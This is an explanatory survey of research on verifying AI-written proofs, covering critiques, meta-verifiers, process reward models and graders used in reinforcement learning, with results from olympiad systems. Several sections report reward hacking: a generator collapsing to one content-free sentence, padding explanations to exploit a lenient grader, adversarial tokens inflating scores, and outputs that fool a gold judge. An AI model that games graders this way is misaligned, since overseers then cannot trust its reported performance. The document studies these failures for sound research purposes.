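Checking a critique is much easier when the checker already knows what the error is. McAleese and colleagues found that raters agreed far more often on whether a critique mentioned a known bug than on whether it was complete or contained trivial complaints. Raters also agreed more often on which of two critiques was better when they had a description of the bug. Critics trained only on code without inserted bugs did much worse in automatic tests, and the researchers suspect that disagreements among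 raters made the training data too noisy.

Kong and colleagues report 96.7% agreement between their meta-verifier and experts, but the meta-verifier had an expert's annotation available, which they say makes the task relatively straightforward. Without the annotation, the same model rejected only 38.7% of the bad proofs. DeepSeek's meta-verifier also works without an annotation, so the 96.7% figure is little evidence of its accuracy.

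### Another critique, or a critique of the critiques?

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested the premise more directly. They recruited 32 people with bachelor's degrees and gave them five sets of 64 multiple-choice questions. For each question, some participants answered and explained their reasoning. Others read two of these answers, wrote a critique comparing them and gave their own answer. Others read the two answers and two critiques, wrote a critique of the critiques and gave their own answer. Participants changed roles from question to question.

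Accuracy rose at each stage. In school mathematics, it went from 66.3% for answers to 82.5% for critiques and 90.6% for critiques of critiques. But these figures don't show that the later tasks were easier, because each stage starts from more accurate work than the last. In the final stage, someone who copied one of the two mathematics critiques at random would already score 82.5% on average.

Wen and colleagues therefore also compared methods that take equal amounts of work. A critique of critiques takes five contributions: two answers, two critiques and a final judgement. Collecting two answers and three critiques, then taking a majority vote among the critiques, requires the same effort. The comparison tests whether the fifth person should judge the two existing critiques or write a third.

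| Questions | One critique | Vote of three critiques | Critique of two critiques | Minutes per critique | Minutes per critique of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 58.1% | 60.8% | 60.9% | 17.0 | 15.8 |
| School mathematics | 82.5% | 86.6% | 90.6% | 14.6 | 15.5 |
| Chinese reading | 78.7% | 84.4% | 84.4% | 13.9 | 10.3 |
| Figure puzzles | 75.0% | 77.1% | 79.7% | 16.0 | 15.0 |
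| Civil service examination | 84.4% | 84.9% | 85.9% | 15.5 | 12.6 |

People were 0 to 4 points more accurate when judging critiques than when writing them. That is about five more right answers over all 320 questions, which could easily be chance. They also finished faster in four of the five sets and felt slightly more confident in most of them. Mathematics had the largest gain in accuracy but was the one set where judging critiques took longer than writing them, perhaps because people had to work through the argument either way.

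A further level, a critique of critiques of critiques, did better than votes that took equal effort by 3.9 points in English reading and 2.6 in mathematics, which are again differences of two or three questions.

#### People judging a model's critiques

The participants then judged the work of two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-72B, on harder mathematics and English questions that the models answered more accurately than the participants did. This is closer to the case meta-verification is meant for, where the checker couldn't do the original task as well.

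| Questions and model | People alone | After the model's answers | After its critiques too | After a further level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Mathematics, 72B | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| English, 7B | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| English, 72B | 34.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

Most of the improvement came from seeing the model's answers. Adding its critiques helped in three of the four cases and hurt in the other, while adding the further level hurt in three and helped in one. Wen and colleagues say that people consistently did better than the model's previous stage, but people did worse in two of the twelve comparisons. The paper also reports no equal-effort votes here, so some of the gain from critiques may reflect the extra work that went into them.

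### Models that judge critiques

A meta-verifier is a model, so the results for people are only indirect evidence. Wen and colleagues ran the same stages with language models alone and found that critiques, at any level, generally struggled to beat the original answers. The most informative cases are those in which the two inputs disagreed. On questions that each model sometimes got right but usually found hard, two small models of 2024 performed as follows:

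| What the model had to judge | Qwen2.5 14B | Gemma2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Two answers, one of them right | 55.5% | 42.3% |
| Two critiques, one of them right | 55.7% | 46.5% |
| Two answers, both wrong | 1.1% | 13.6% |
| Two critiques, both wrong | 1.6% | 4.8% |

Copying one of two conflicting inputs at random would give 50%. Qwen did slightly better, but it was no better at telling right critiques from wrong ones than at telling right answers from wrong ones. Gemma improved by about four points but stayed below 50%. When both critiques were wrong, each model recovered the right answer in at most 5% of cases.

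The comparison may be somewhat biased against the premise, because a question on which the critiques still disagree is probably harder than one on which only the answers disagree. Current models are also much stronger, and DeepSeek trained its meta-verifier for the job, while Wen and colleagues only prompted theirs. But the result from Wen and colleagues gives no reason to think that a model is automatically better at judging critiques.

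Even in 2022, a model seemed to benefit from checking its own critiques. Saunders and colleagues had a model rewrite its summaries, either directly or in response to one of its own critiques. The critique-based rewrites were better than the direct ones only when the model wrote several critiques and used the one it rated most helpful. Choosing among several direct rewrites, with similar computation, looked at least as good.

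#### A judge that grades its own judgements

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) has a model check its own judgements without any outside reference. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote responses to ordinary requests, scored them from 1 to 5 with a written explanation, and then compared pairs of its own judgements to decide which was more accurate. In each round it wrote seven responses to each of 5,000 prompts and judged every response eleven times. Training then favoured the better responses and, in the first two of four rounds, the better judgements.

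The responses improved on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares a model's responses with those of a stronger model. The win rate, corrected for length, rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. The same procedure without training on judgements reached 35.5%, so grading the judgements added about four points by this measure.

The evidence that the judging itself improved is weaker. On 170 pairs of responses, the final judge matched GPT-4's preference 57.4% of the time, compared with 53.0% for the version not trained on judgements and 56.0% for the original model. The gap between the two trained versions is about eight pairs, and random guessing would match half the time. In another test, where each judge picked its own best and worst responses, the two trained versions tied at about 64% by the last round.

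The model became steadily less discriminating over training when choosing between judgements. It preferred the judgement with the higher score 63% of the time before the first round of this training and 98% of the time afterwards. When two judgements gave the same score, it chose the first one 48% of the time before that round and 88% afterwards. A model can follow both rules without reading the explanations. The judge learned from these choices to give higher scores, and its average rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to distinguish good responses from better ones.

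Experts graded the critiques that DeepSeek's meta-verifier learned from, a safeguard this model lacked. Their grades should make such shortcuts less rewarding, but they don't establish how often the trained meta-verifier confirms an invented error.

The medical audit by Masimov and colleagues gives a rough figure for a more recent model, GPT-5.4, which upheld 48% of the smaller verifier's mistaken refutations. If meta-checks confirmed invented flaws that often, instead of the 10% assumed in the earlier example of automatic labelling, the program would mislabel about 53% of sound proofs rather than 1.4%. Checking medical claims is a different task from checking proofs, so the 53% isn't an estimate for DeepSeek's system. But it shows how much automatic labelling depends on how often meta-checks confirm invented flaws, a rate that Shao and colleagues don't report.

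## What happens when models are optimised against learned graders

That rate can also rise during training, because the verifier earns reward for whatever the meta-verifier approves. The closest evidence on how much it can rise comes from models trained against other graders, such as process reward models and language-model judges.

### Higher scores without better reasoning

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, tested PRMs from two families, Skywork and Qwen. They first edited solutions or the problems that came with them. A good PRM should ignore changes of wording and lower its scores sharply when the reasoning no longer holds. These are the average changes in score for the 7-billion-parameter PRMs, on a scale from 0 to 1:

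| Edit | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the solution | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Insert an unfounded assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Change the numbers in the problem only | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Swap in an unrelated problem | −0.32 | −0.20 |

Both PRMs were insensitive to wording, but neither reliably detected when a solution belonged to a different problem. According to the paper's text, Skywork did detect this and Qwen mostly didn't, which is hard to reconcile with these averages.

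The researchers then searched for text that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. A smaller Skywork PRM, with 1.5 billion parameters, gave eight solutions not used in the search an average score of 0.31, which rose to 0.92 with 100 added tokens. The same kind of search raised scores by at most 0.07 on the larger Skywork model and by no notable amount on Qwen.

Qwen's resistance did not carry over to training. Tiwari and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter generator on AIME problems with GRPO, using only a PRM's score as the reward. With Qwen as the PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps while accuracy fell to zero. The generator had learned to answer every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." Qwen scores a solution by its worst step, and this sentence makes no mathematical claim that could be wrong. Training could replace the whole solution with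 that sentence, while the earlier search could only add text to a flawed solution.

When the generator was trained against the small Skywork PRM, its reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, but its accuracy never passed 4%. To see what the PRM was rewarding, the researchers reworded the trained generator's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. The average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472, compared with 0.246 for the untrained generator. Rewording removed 43% of the gain, and the paper attributes that share to style. The other 57% may not reflect better reasoning either, because rewording can leave elaborate but wrong working intact. The low accuracy is limited evidence against the PRM, because a generator this small might have learned little on AIME problems from any reward.

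These PRMs grade the steps of the solution a model submits. A model's private chain of thought, the working it writes before answering, is a separate target for grading. OpenAI (2026) says in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that its automated graders do not see the chain of thought.

### Checking the reasons exactly

Right answers are only a rough measure of sound reasoning. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task where a program can grade the reasons directly. An ordered list of rules allows or blocks an AI agent's action based on ten features, such as the tool, the target and the user's role. A 4-billion-parameter model has to explain each decision by citing the features responsible.

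The features can combine in only 124,416 ways, so a program can try them all. It lists every minimal sufficient reason, meaning a set of features that guarantees the decision whatever the others are, and from which nothing can be dropped. An explanation's precision $P$ is the share of its cited features that belong to some minimal reason. Its recall $R$ is the largest share of any one minimal reason that it cites. Apart from penalties for excessive length and for misstating the decision, the exact reward is

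$$r^*=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Suppose three features determine a decision. An explanation that cites exactly those three gets a reward of 1. Adding five irrelevant features lowers its precision to 3/8 and its reward to 0.55.

The researchers degraded this grader in seven ways and trained the model against each version for 150 steps. The exact program also scored every output, but those scores were not used in training. Before training, the model's faithfulness (its average exact reward on 96 held-out cases) was 0.731. Where the table gives two final figures, they come from two runs.

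| Grader used in training | Its fault | Selection error | Final faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact program | None | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | Ignores irrelevant citations | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | Drops precision from the formula | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Decision only | Ignores the reasons | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| Noisy reading | Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
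| Coarse categories | Confuses related features | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Outdated rules | Lacks one rule | 0.02–0.04 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language-model judge | Replaces the program that reads the citations | 0.090 | 0.865 |

The sufficiency grader checks whether the cited features are enough to guarantee the decision. Extra citations carried no penalty, so the model padded its explanations from 6.0 cited features to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other. At the end of the first run, this grader gave the held-out explanations an average score of 0.940, although their true faithfulness had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. When Wang, Wang and colleagues rewarded a verifier for covering a human's points, it similarly produced far too many criticisms.

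Rewarding only the decision corresponds to training a verifier only on its scores. Here it taught the model almost nothing, because the model already stated nearly every decision correctly. In 137 of the 150 training steps, all its attempts earned the same reward and so gave no signal. Faithfulness did not clearly change, ending at 0.714 with a standard error of 0.024. A verifier that judges difficult proofs gets many verdicts wrong, so rewarding its verdicts would give it much more training signal.

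#### Predicting the failure before training

The selection errors come from an audit that needs no training run. The researchers wrote explanations with known citations, paired them, and counted how often a grader preferred the worse one, with ties counting as half. A grader that ignores the reasons has a selection error of 0.504, about the same as chance. The audit also recorded whether each grader's scores were too high or too low on average.

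Selection error isn't enough by itself, since the decision-only grader had the highest and did less damage than the sufficiency grader. A grader also has to give different rewards to different attempts before it can mislead training. With $s$ for the selection error on the training tasks and $u$ for the share of steps in which rewards differed, the faithfulness lost relative to the exact grader roughly followed

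$$\text{damage}\approx\beta\,s\,u,$$

where $\beta$ was 1.81 for graders that scored too high and 0.77 for those that scored too low. Arunkumar and colleagues explain the difference by what the model can do about the error. A generous grader gives it something to exploit, such as padding, while a harsh one mislabels good work and wastes the signal.

The researchers measured $s$ on the training tasks after the first set of runs had finished, so this fit was not a forecast. They then repeated the experiment with other software and a second model. The sufficiency grader did damage in all ten new runs, by more than two standard errors in seven of them. But the damage ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 originally, and none of the explanations they tested accounted for the difference. The audit therefore looks useful for spotting a dangerous grader, but not for estimating how much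 harm it will do.

The result with the language-model judge is encouraging, though it comes from a single run. The model trained against this judge did as well as models trained on the exact reward. The researchers had informally expected the model to exploit the judge because it scored explanations too generously at the start of training, but the audit showed that the judge seldom ranked explanations wrongly.

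### False accepts, false rejects and shared errors

*Checking the Checkers* similarly concludes from 58 studies that an error's effect depends more on whether the model can learn to trigger it than on how often it occurs. If a grader's mistakes are random, *Rate or Fate?* (2026) predicts that learning slows but continues as long as $J$ is positive. *Checking the Checkers* reports that at $J=0.3$, a model trained on programming tasks scored 16.0 when most of the errors were false rejects and 14.6 when most were false accepts, compared with 20.8 with no errors. The evidence on random errors is mixed, though, since Arunkumar and colleagues cite an experiment on GSM8K where false rejects did more harm than false accepts.

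The difference is much larger for errors that follow a pattern. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted such errors in a checker for sums with decimals. When the checker rejected right answers in one common format, the model switched formats and eventually did about as well as usual. When the checker accepted any output containing a particular word, accuracy stalled at 64.3% if the word was "Certainly" and collapsed to 0.6% if it was "python", compared with 85.6% under an accurate checker. The model could put "Certainly" in front of sound working, but "python" led it to write code it couldn't run and make up the output.

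A grader can also accept bad work without teaching the model to produce more of it. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined programming tests that let some faulty programs pass. These tests inflated the training reward, but the share of reward that went to wrongly accepted programs didn't grow, and accuracy on separate tests hardly changed.

Language-model judges vary in the same way. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared GPT-4o-mini with GPT-OSS-120B as graders of medical and scientific answers. The model's quality peaked at step 200 when it was trained against GPT-4o-mini, the weaker judge, but was still improving at the end of training against GPT-OSS-120B. *Checking the Checkers* adds that, in the medical runs with the weaker judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers didn't meet grew from 39% to 65%.

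Sampling more attempts per problem gives limited protection, because a grader tends to make the same mistake on similar outputs. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, found a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's errors within groups of eight solutions. By a standard formula from survey sampling, eight scores with that correlation are worth

$$\frac{8}{1+7\times0.53}\approx1.7$$

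independent ones. Some of the correlation may simply reflect the fact that hard problems produce more errors, which Xin didn't separate out.

Under GRPO, a grading error that affects every solution in a group equally does little harm, because equal rewards give no training signal. Errors that affect only some of the group do the damage. For example, if eight solutions all reach the right answer, some as a decimal and some as a fraction, and the checker accepts only the decimals, the model learns to write decimals.

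### The same pressure on a meta-verifier

DeepSeek's method trains the verifier with a reward that depends partly on the meta-verifier. Suppose the verifier writes four critiques of a proof that deserves 0, and all four correctly score it 0. One identifies a subtle flaw, but the meta-verifier can't follow the argument and gives that critique 0. The other three make the same plausible but false objection, which the meta-verifier accepts each time. The accurate critique gets an advantage of −1.73 and the others get +0.58 each, so training discourages the only accurate critique. More samples wouldn't help if the meta-verifier kept making the same mistakes.

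The expert's score limits this problem to flawed proofs, because a verifier that marks down a sound proof still loses reward, even if its critique is convincing. It also prevents a collapse like the one Tiwari and colleagues saw. If the meta-verifier's grade were the whole reward, the verifier could learn to report no defects, since a critique that reports none gets full marks.

False rejects may harm a verifier more than they harmed the model in the arithmetic experiment, because that model could express a right answer in another format. A proof may have only one fatal flaw. If the meta-verifier keeps rejecting a correct description of that flaw, the verifier has no other true objection to offer, and it may score higher with a false objection that is more plausible.

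Researchers could audit a meta-verifier as Arunkumar and colleagues audited their graders, by pairing true critiques with false ones. If the meta-verifier simply confirms or rejects each critique, its selection error is

$$\frac{1-J}{2},$$

where $J$ is the share of true critiques it confirms minus the share of false ones. In the medical audit by Masimov and colleagues, GPT-5.4 upheld 82% of the correct refutations and 48% of the mistaken ones. That gives a selection error of about 0.33, higher than the 0.208 of the sufficiency grader. The two tests used different material, and nobody had trained GPT-5.4 for this job, so a trained meta-verifier might do far better. But the comparison suggests that a checker can look useful and still be a risky source of reward.

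Auditing a meta-verifier once, before training, wouldn't be enough, because its accuracy could fall as the verifier's false critiques become more sophisticated. *Checking the Checkers* describes a similar drop in a verifier tested outside reinforcement learning, which rejected 68% of the bad solutions from a weak generator but only 17% of those from a strong one.

### Who checks the meta-verifier?

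A third model could grade the meta-verifier's judgements, and a fourth could grade the third's, but this regress has no natural end, and adding a level may only move the problem. *Checking the Checkers* reports an experiment in which researchers trained models against language-model judges and used a separate "gold" judge to measure quality. When the training judge didn't reason before scoring, the trained models exploited it. When the training judge did reason first, the gold judge rated the models highly, but their outputs turned out to fool the gold judge too. This is the nearest parallel to a verifier that learns to deceive its meta-verifier, though the experiment concerned general responses, not critiques of proofs.

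#### Ending in expert labels

The chain can end with human experts, as it does for DeepSeek's meta-verifier. But the verifier's critiques change during training, so the experts would have to keep grading, perhaps often. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment by Egashira and colleagues in which training that would have plateaued was only delayed when a perfect checker was used on every tenth step. Preventing a collapse required a perfect check on every second step, and even then the model kept producing the trigger word.

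Experts could have less to label if researchers chose what to show them. *Checking the Checkers* cites a study of models that learned from their own majority votes. Supplying true labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers targeted which problems to label, but not when they picked them at random. For a meta-verifier, sensible targets would be critiques on which repeated meta-checks disagree. This would still miss errors on which the meta-checks all agree, such as the invalid symmetry argument that passed every judgement in the Nemotron audit.

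Retraining a grader on its known failures also helps, but new inputs can still fool it. In another study that *Checking the Checkers* reviews, researchers retrained a judge on inputs that had fooled it. This prevented all eight collapses caused by false accepts, but a new search found inputs that the retrained judge wrongly accepted between 9% and 31% of the time.

#### Ending in an easy check

The regress also stops if the last task is simple enough to check reliably. A short program could settle many simple objections, such as the claim that the crates solution leaves out Thursday's sales. Zhang and colleagues similarly used a formula to score the boxes in their experiment.

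However, an easy check still has to measure the right thing. The sufficiency grader judged sufficiency without error, but the model exploited it because sufficiency isn't the same as faithfulness. If a meta-verifier checked only whether a critique quoted the proof accurately, a verifier could pass by quoting a sound step and calling it wrong. Many serious objections also can't be checked easily.

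#### Ending in a formal proof checker

Lean is a programming language and proof assistant in which a small trusted program, the kernel, checks every inference. Mathematicians write a Lean proof as a series of commands called tactics, each of which transforms what remains to be proved. Because Lean reports which tactics fail, it can grade steps without human labels or a learned PRM. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) used these reports as rewards.

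If the whole proof passes, every tactic scores 1. If it fails, tactics before the first error score −0.05, and the first tactic with an error and every tactic after it score −0.1. Kim and Yun subtract the group's average proof reward from each tactic's score. They add the result to the usual GRPO advantage only at the tactic's first token, which normally names the tactic.

If one of four attempts succeeds, the average is 0.25. The successful proof has an advantage of +1.73 and gets an extra 0.75 at the start of each tactic. The failed proofs have an advantage of −0.58 and get an extra −0.30 at the start of each tactic before the first error, and −0.35 from there on. A valid step in a failed proof therefore never earns a positive reward. This closes the loophole that Tiwari and colleagues found in the Qwen PRM, because a generator gains nothing from harmless steps that make no progress.

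The improvement in proving was small. Kim and Yun trained STP-Lean, a 7-billion-parameter prover, and measured the share of problems it solved within 64 attempts. On MiniF2F, a set of formalised competition problems, combining step rewards with a reward for complete proofs raised that share from 56.7% to 59.2%, about 1.3 points higher than with the reward for complete proofs alone. On ProofNet, which covers undergraduate mathematics, both methods scored 19.0%, and the prover had scored 19.1% before this training. Step rewards alone did worse than the combination on both tests. Kim and Yun didn't compare Lean with a learned PRM, so the experiment shows that sound step rewards are practical, but not how much accuracy a generator gains from a grader it can't exploit.

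Lean's kernel certifies only that a proof establishes the formal statement, which may differ in meaning from the original problem. *Checking the Checkers* cites an audit of five formal benchmarks that reported 4,833 defects, 398 of them confirmed by machine, including trivially true and unprovable statements. A person or model still has to check the translation, so Lean removes only part of the regress.

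Translation is one obstacle to checking critiques of ordinary prose proofs in Lean. Another is that a meta-verifier often has to judge whether the written argument justifies a claim, which a formal proof of the claim doesn't settle. If somebody formalised the true step that a ProofVerifier critique rejected in the SOS game, a Lean proof of that step could refute the critique. But many good objections are to arguments for true statements. The circle is the shortest curve around a given area, but a formal proof of that fact would not answer the expert who objected that the model's proof never shows that a shortest curve exists.

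## What whole systems achieved at mathematics competitions

Several recent systems write, check and revise proofs in ordinary prose, without a formal proof checker. Some have reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), which sets six problems worth 7 points each. Language models write the critiques in these systems, so an invented error can mislead the revision. Only some of the systems check the critiques before acting on them.

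### A prompted model that reviews its own error reports

Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, didn't train a model. They gave an existing one a series of prompts:

1. The model writes a solution, then tries to improve it.
2. Acting as the verifier, it goes through the solution step by step and writes a "bug report".
3. In an optional step, it reviews the report and deletes any item that isn't a real problem.
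4. It revises the solution in light of the report, and the program returns to step 2.
5. Before accepting a solution, the program runs the verifier five times and requires a pass every time.

In the bug report, the verifier classifies each problem as a critical error, which breaks the argument, or a justification gap, where a claim may be true but lacks support. It also has to quote the relevant passage, which should make false reports easier to spot.

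The optional step is meta-verification done by prompting. If a bug report on the crates solution objected both to the confusion in step 3 and to a supposed omission of Thursday's sales, the review should delete the objection about Thursday. If the verifier had missed the wrong sum in step 2, the review would not add it. The model can also dispute an item while revising, and the prompts then encourage it to reword the passage, as an author might after a referee misreads a paper.

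Huang and Yang describe the verifier's reliability only from experience. They say it seldom misses a critical error but sometimes demands justification for steps that a mathematician would find nearly trivial. They don't report how many items the review deleted, or how often it was right to delete them.

Huang and Yang report that their pipeline solved five of the six IMO 2025 problems with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5 as the model. They judged the solutions themselves and printed the proofs as evidence. MathArena, a project that tests models on new competition problems, had earlier asked each model to write 32 solutions per problem and pick the best for human graders. GPT-5's chosen solutions earned 38.1% of the points, Gemini 2.5 Pro's earned 31.6% and Grok-4's earned 21.4%. Huang and Yang put their own accuracy at 85.7%, although five out of six is 83.3%. Their first Gemini solutions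 to Problems 1 and 2 relied on hints about which method to use, but later runs solved both without hints, using more computation.

The best evidence for the pipeline comes from the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for University Students, which took place after the code's release. MathArena ran the published code on the contest problems with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The pipeline scored 94.5%, which would have placed third among 434 human entrants, while the model alone scored 57.7%.

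That is a large gain, and the people who measured it had not designed the method. But the pipeline combines extra reasoning time, criticism, revision and repeated checks, and the comparison doesn't separate their effects. The extra reasoning time alone could matter a lot, because Gemini's first attempt at an IMO problem almost always used up its allowance of 32,768 thinking tokens. Huang and Yang don't compare the pipeline with and without the review of the bug report.

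### DeepSeekMath-V2's search and its scores

For the hardest contest problems, Shao and colleagues used their final generator both to write proofs and to verify them. The search starts with 64 proofs and 64 critiques of each. Each round takes the 64 proofs with the highest average scores and pairs each with eight of its critiques. The generator writes one revised proof from each pair, 512 in all. The search ends when a proof passes all 64 checks, or after 16 rounds.

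The search chooses the eight critiques at random but gives priority to those that report a problem. The description includes no meta-check at this stage. If 63 critiques approve a proof and one objects, the objection will therefore reach the generator, whether it is true or invented. DeepSeek's system depends on what the verifier learned in training, whereas Huang and Yang's pipeline can filter the critiques while it runs.

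Mathematical experts graded the highest-scoring proof for each contest problem:

| Contest | Fully solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6, with partial credit on another | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024, for North American undergraduates | 11 of 12, with minor errors in the other | 118 of 120 |

The first two scores are at gold-medal level, and the best human score on that Putnam was 90. These are strong results, but the contests' official graders didn't score them. All three contests were also over when the paper appeared, and Shao and colleagues don't describe checking whether the model had seen solutions in training.

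Experts also graded the system on IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 olympiad-style problems from Google DeepMind. The system beat DeepMind's gold-medal system on the easier half and was competitive on the harder half.

The paper's other comparisons depend on DeepSeek's verifier. On 91 in-house problems, DeepSeekMath-V2 outscored GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in every branch of mathematics when that verifier graded the proofs by majority vote. This is much weaker evidence, because DeepSeek had trained its generator to score well with versions of the same verifier, and the other two models had no such training. DeepSeekMath-V2's proofs could score higher just by avoiding whatever the verifier marks down.

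The contests provide a small test of the verifier against people. Shao and colleagues report that the proofs of all 20 fully solved problems passed all 64 checks. On the four other problems, the model "typically" identified the real faults in its own proofs. That wording allows for exceptions, and a single one would mean that one in 21 unanimously accepted proofs was wrong.

### Requiring every check to agree

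Huang and Yang's five passes and DeepSeek's 64 are both forms of pessimistic verification, which accepts a proof only if every run accepts it. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* justifies this rule on the grounds that a typical verifier overlooks subtle errors on most runs, so a majority vote repeats the oversight. One run that finds the error is more informative than several that don't. On 300 graded olympiad solutions, adding runs hardly changed the results of majority voting but kept improving those of the pessimistic rule.

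The paper's preferred version checks the whole proof, then its halves, then its quarters, and stops at the first reported error. With GPT-5-mini as the verifier, this raised balanced F1 from 78.0% for a single check to 84.9%. The true positive rate fell from 92.3% to 85.7%, so the verifier rejected more correct proofs.

The rule works well only if most objections are sound. The paper's reviewers found that this was so for GPT-5 but not for Qwen3-30B-A3B, whose objections to highly graded proofs were mostly unwarranted. The number of checks also matters. If a verifier raises a false alarm on a sound proof with probability $q$, and its runs are independent, the proof passes all 64 checks with probability

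$$(1-q)^{64}.$$

The chance that a sound revision passes is 53% when the false-alarm rate $q$ is 1%, 3.8% when it is 5%, and 0.12% when it is 10%. A large search can tolerate some of these losses. If all 512 revisions in a round were sound, about 19 would pass at a false-alarm rate of 5%, but on average fewer than one would pass at 10%.

Meta-verification may help the revisions more than this acceptance rule. DeepSeek's score reward already discouraged the verifier from marking down sound proofs. The meta-verifier mainly penalised false reasons for marking down flawed proofs, and a generator would act on those reasons when revising.

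The same paper tested acceptance rules in a problem-solving loop modelled on Huang and Yang's. Gemini 3 Pro attempted IMO 2025, and the researchers graded its proofs with a marking scheme:

| Method | Points out of 42 | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| One direct attempt | 13 | 129,000 |
| Revision until 12 whole-proof checks all pass | 17 | 1,310,000 |
| Revision until checks of the whole proof and its parts all pass | 22 | 985,000 |

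Checking the parts cost less than repeating the whole check and scored five points more. But four of those points came from Problem 1, and the table reports only one run of each method. Both loops also scored two points less than the direct attempt on Problem 5, either by chance or perhaps because revision made a good solution worse.

On a second set of 12 very hard problems, the loop did turn some correct solutions into wrong ones, although accuracy still rose substantially by the end. The researchers don't say how often this happened or whether invented errors were responsible. Checking each critique before revising the solution would be one way to prevent it.

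### NVIDIA's system at IMO 2026

Moshkov and colleagues officially entered their Nemotron system in IMO 2026. It scored 30 out of 42, one point above the gold-medal cutoff. Official graders marked every proof, so this is the best-supported result in this section.

The system uses three versions of Nemotron 3 Ultra: the original model, one that NVIDIA trained by supervised fine-tuning (imitating worked examples), and one that it trained by reinforcement learning. All three write proofs, and the last two also verify them.

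The search begins with 384 proofs per problem, written under eight prompts that suggest different strategies. Each verifier judges every proof eight times, and the system accepts a proof only if all 16 judgements give it full marks. Otherwise it selects up to 16 of the best proofs, gives each to the three generators with up to eight critiques, and collects 192 revisions. The process can repeat for up to eight rounds. To choose among the finalists, all three versions grade each one 16 times on the 7-point IMO scale.

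#### Where meta-verification came in

Meta-verification played a small part in this system. The fine-tuned version was trained on 414,890 examples, of which 52,016 (about one in eight) showed a model grading a critique. Another 236,360 showed ordinary verification, and the rest showed proof writing or revision. The version trained by reinforcement learning started from the original model, so it was not trained on those examples, and its reward omitted the self-critique term that DeepSeek had used.

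The contest system itself didn't use the meta-verification prompt. Critiques went to the generators without a separate check, as in DeepSeek's search.

#### What the verification tests found

Moshkov and colleagues also compared other panels of verifiers in their audit of 300 proofs, with a jury of three outside models as the judge. The balanced F1 scores below follow from the two error rates.

| Judgements that must all give full marks | Incorrect proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected | Balanced F1 |
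|---|---|---|---|
| 8 by the original model | 31.6% | 22.8% | 0.73 |
| 8 by the reinforcement-learning version | 12.4% | 64.2% | 0.51 |
| 8 by the fine-tuned version | 4.5% | 69.1% | 0.47 |
| 8 each by the original and fine-tuned versions | 3.4% | 75.6% | 0.39 |
| 8 each by the two trained versions, as at the contest | 1.1% | 81.3% | 0.31 |

The contest panel has the worst balanced F1 in the table, but it was a sensible choice because a wrong acceptance would end the search, while a wrong rejection would only prolong it. Balanced F1 gives the two mistakes equal weight, so a developer who chose a verifier by that score would have picked the wrong one for this search.

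The two trained versions were useful together because they made different mistakes. The fine-tuned version, used alone, accepted eight incorrect proofs. The reinforcement-learning version rejected six of those, while the original model rejected only two. A second verifier can therefore catch some errors the first one missed, which a meta-verifier that reads only the reported errors can't do.

Of the three versions, the fine-tuned one accepted the fewest incorrect proofs, and it was the only one trained on the meta-verification examples. But it was also trained on over four times as many ordinary verification examples, and no version fine-tuned without the meta-verification examples is available for comparison.

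Another experiment tested how much weight to give a lone objection. The researchers noticed that when judgements of a proof conflicted, the lowest often identified a serious gap that the average score hid. They therefore tried revising the proofs with the fewest scores of zero first. Of 51 problems still unsolved after the first round, this method solved 22 in the next round, while ranking by average score solved 18. A problem counted as solved if the system's own verifier accepted a proof. Minority objections were evidently not all noise, but ranking by them brought no lasting gain, since both methods ended with 44 problems solved.

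Reducing verification had a clearer drawback. The researchers tried choosing which first-round proofs to revise after three judgements each instead of up to 64. In 44% of the problems they examined, this discarded the early proof that the standard system had later developed into an accepted one. Human experts graded 14 of the accepted proofs that would have been lost and found 13 fully correct. The other was for a problem with a faulty statement.

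#### A blind spot that the models shared

The official graders gave the system full marks on four problems but only one point each on Problems 3 and 6. The system kept a running estimate of its total by scaling the best average verifier score on each problem to 7 points. Afterwards, the outside jury graded every proof that had raised this estimate.

The verifier's and the jury's estimates stayed close to each other throughout the run, and both ended at about 32 points, two more than the official graders awarded. The whole difference came from Problems 3 and 6, where the official graders gave one point each and both the verifier and the jury gave more. Moshkov and colleagues conclude that the error probably reflects a blind spot common to model-based verification, not just noise in their own verifier.

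The overestimate was small. If the verifier and the jury both gave full marks to the four solved problems, they awarded about 4 of the 14 points for the other two, while the official graders awarded 2. They overvalued partial work but did not mistake it for complete proofs. The search on both unsolved problems also ran until time expired, which suggests that no proof of either passed all 16 judgements. The strict acceptance rule seems to have kept out incomplete proofs even though the average scores were too generous.

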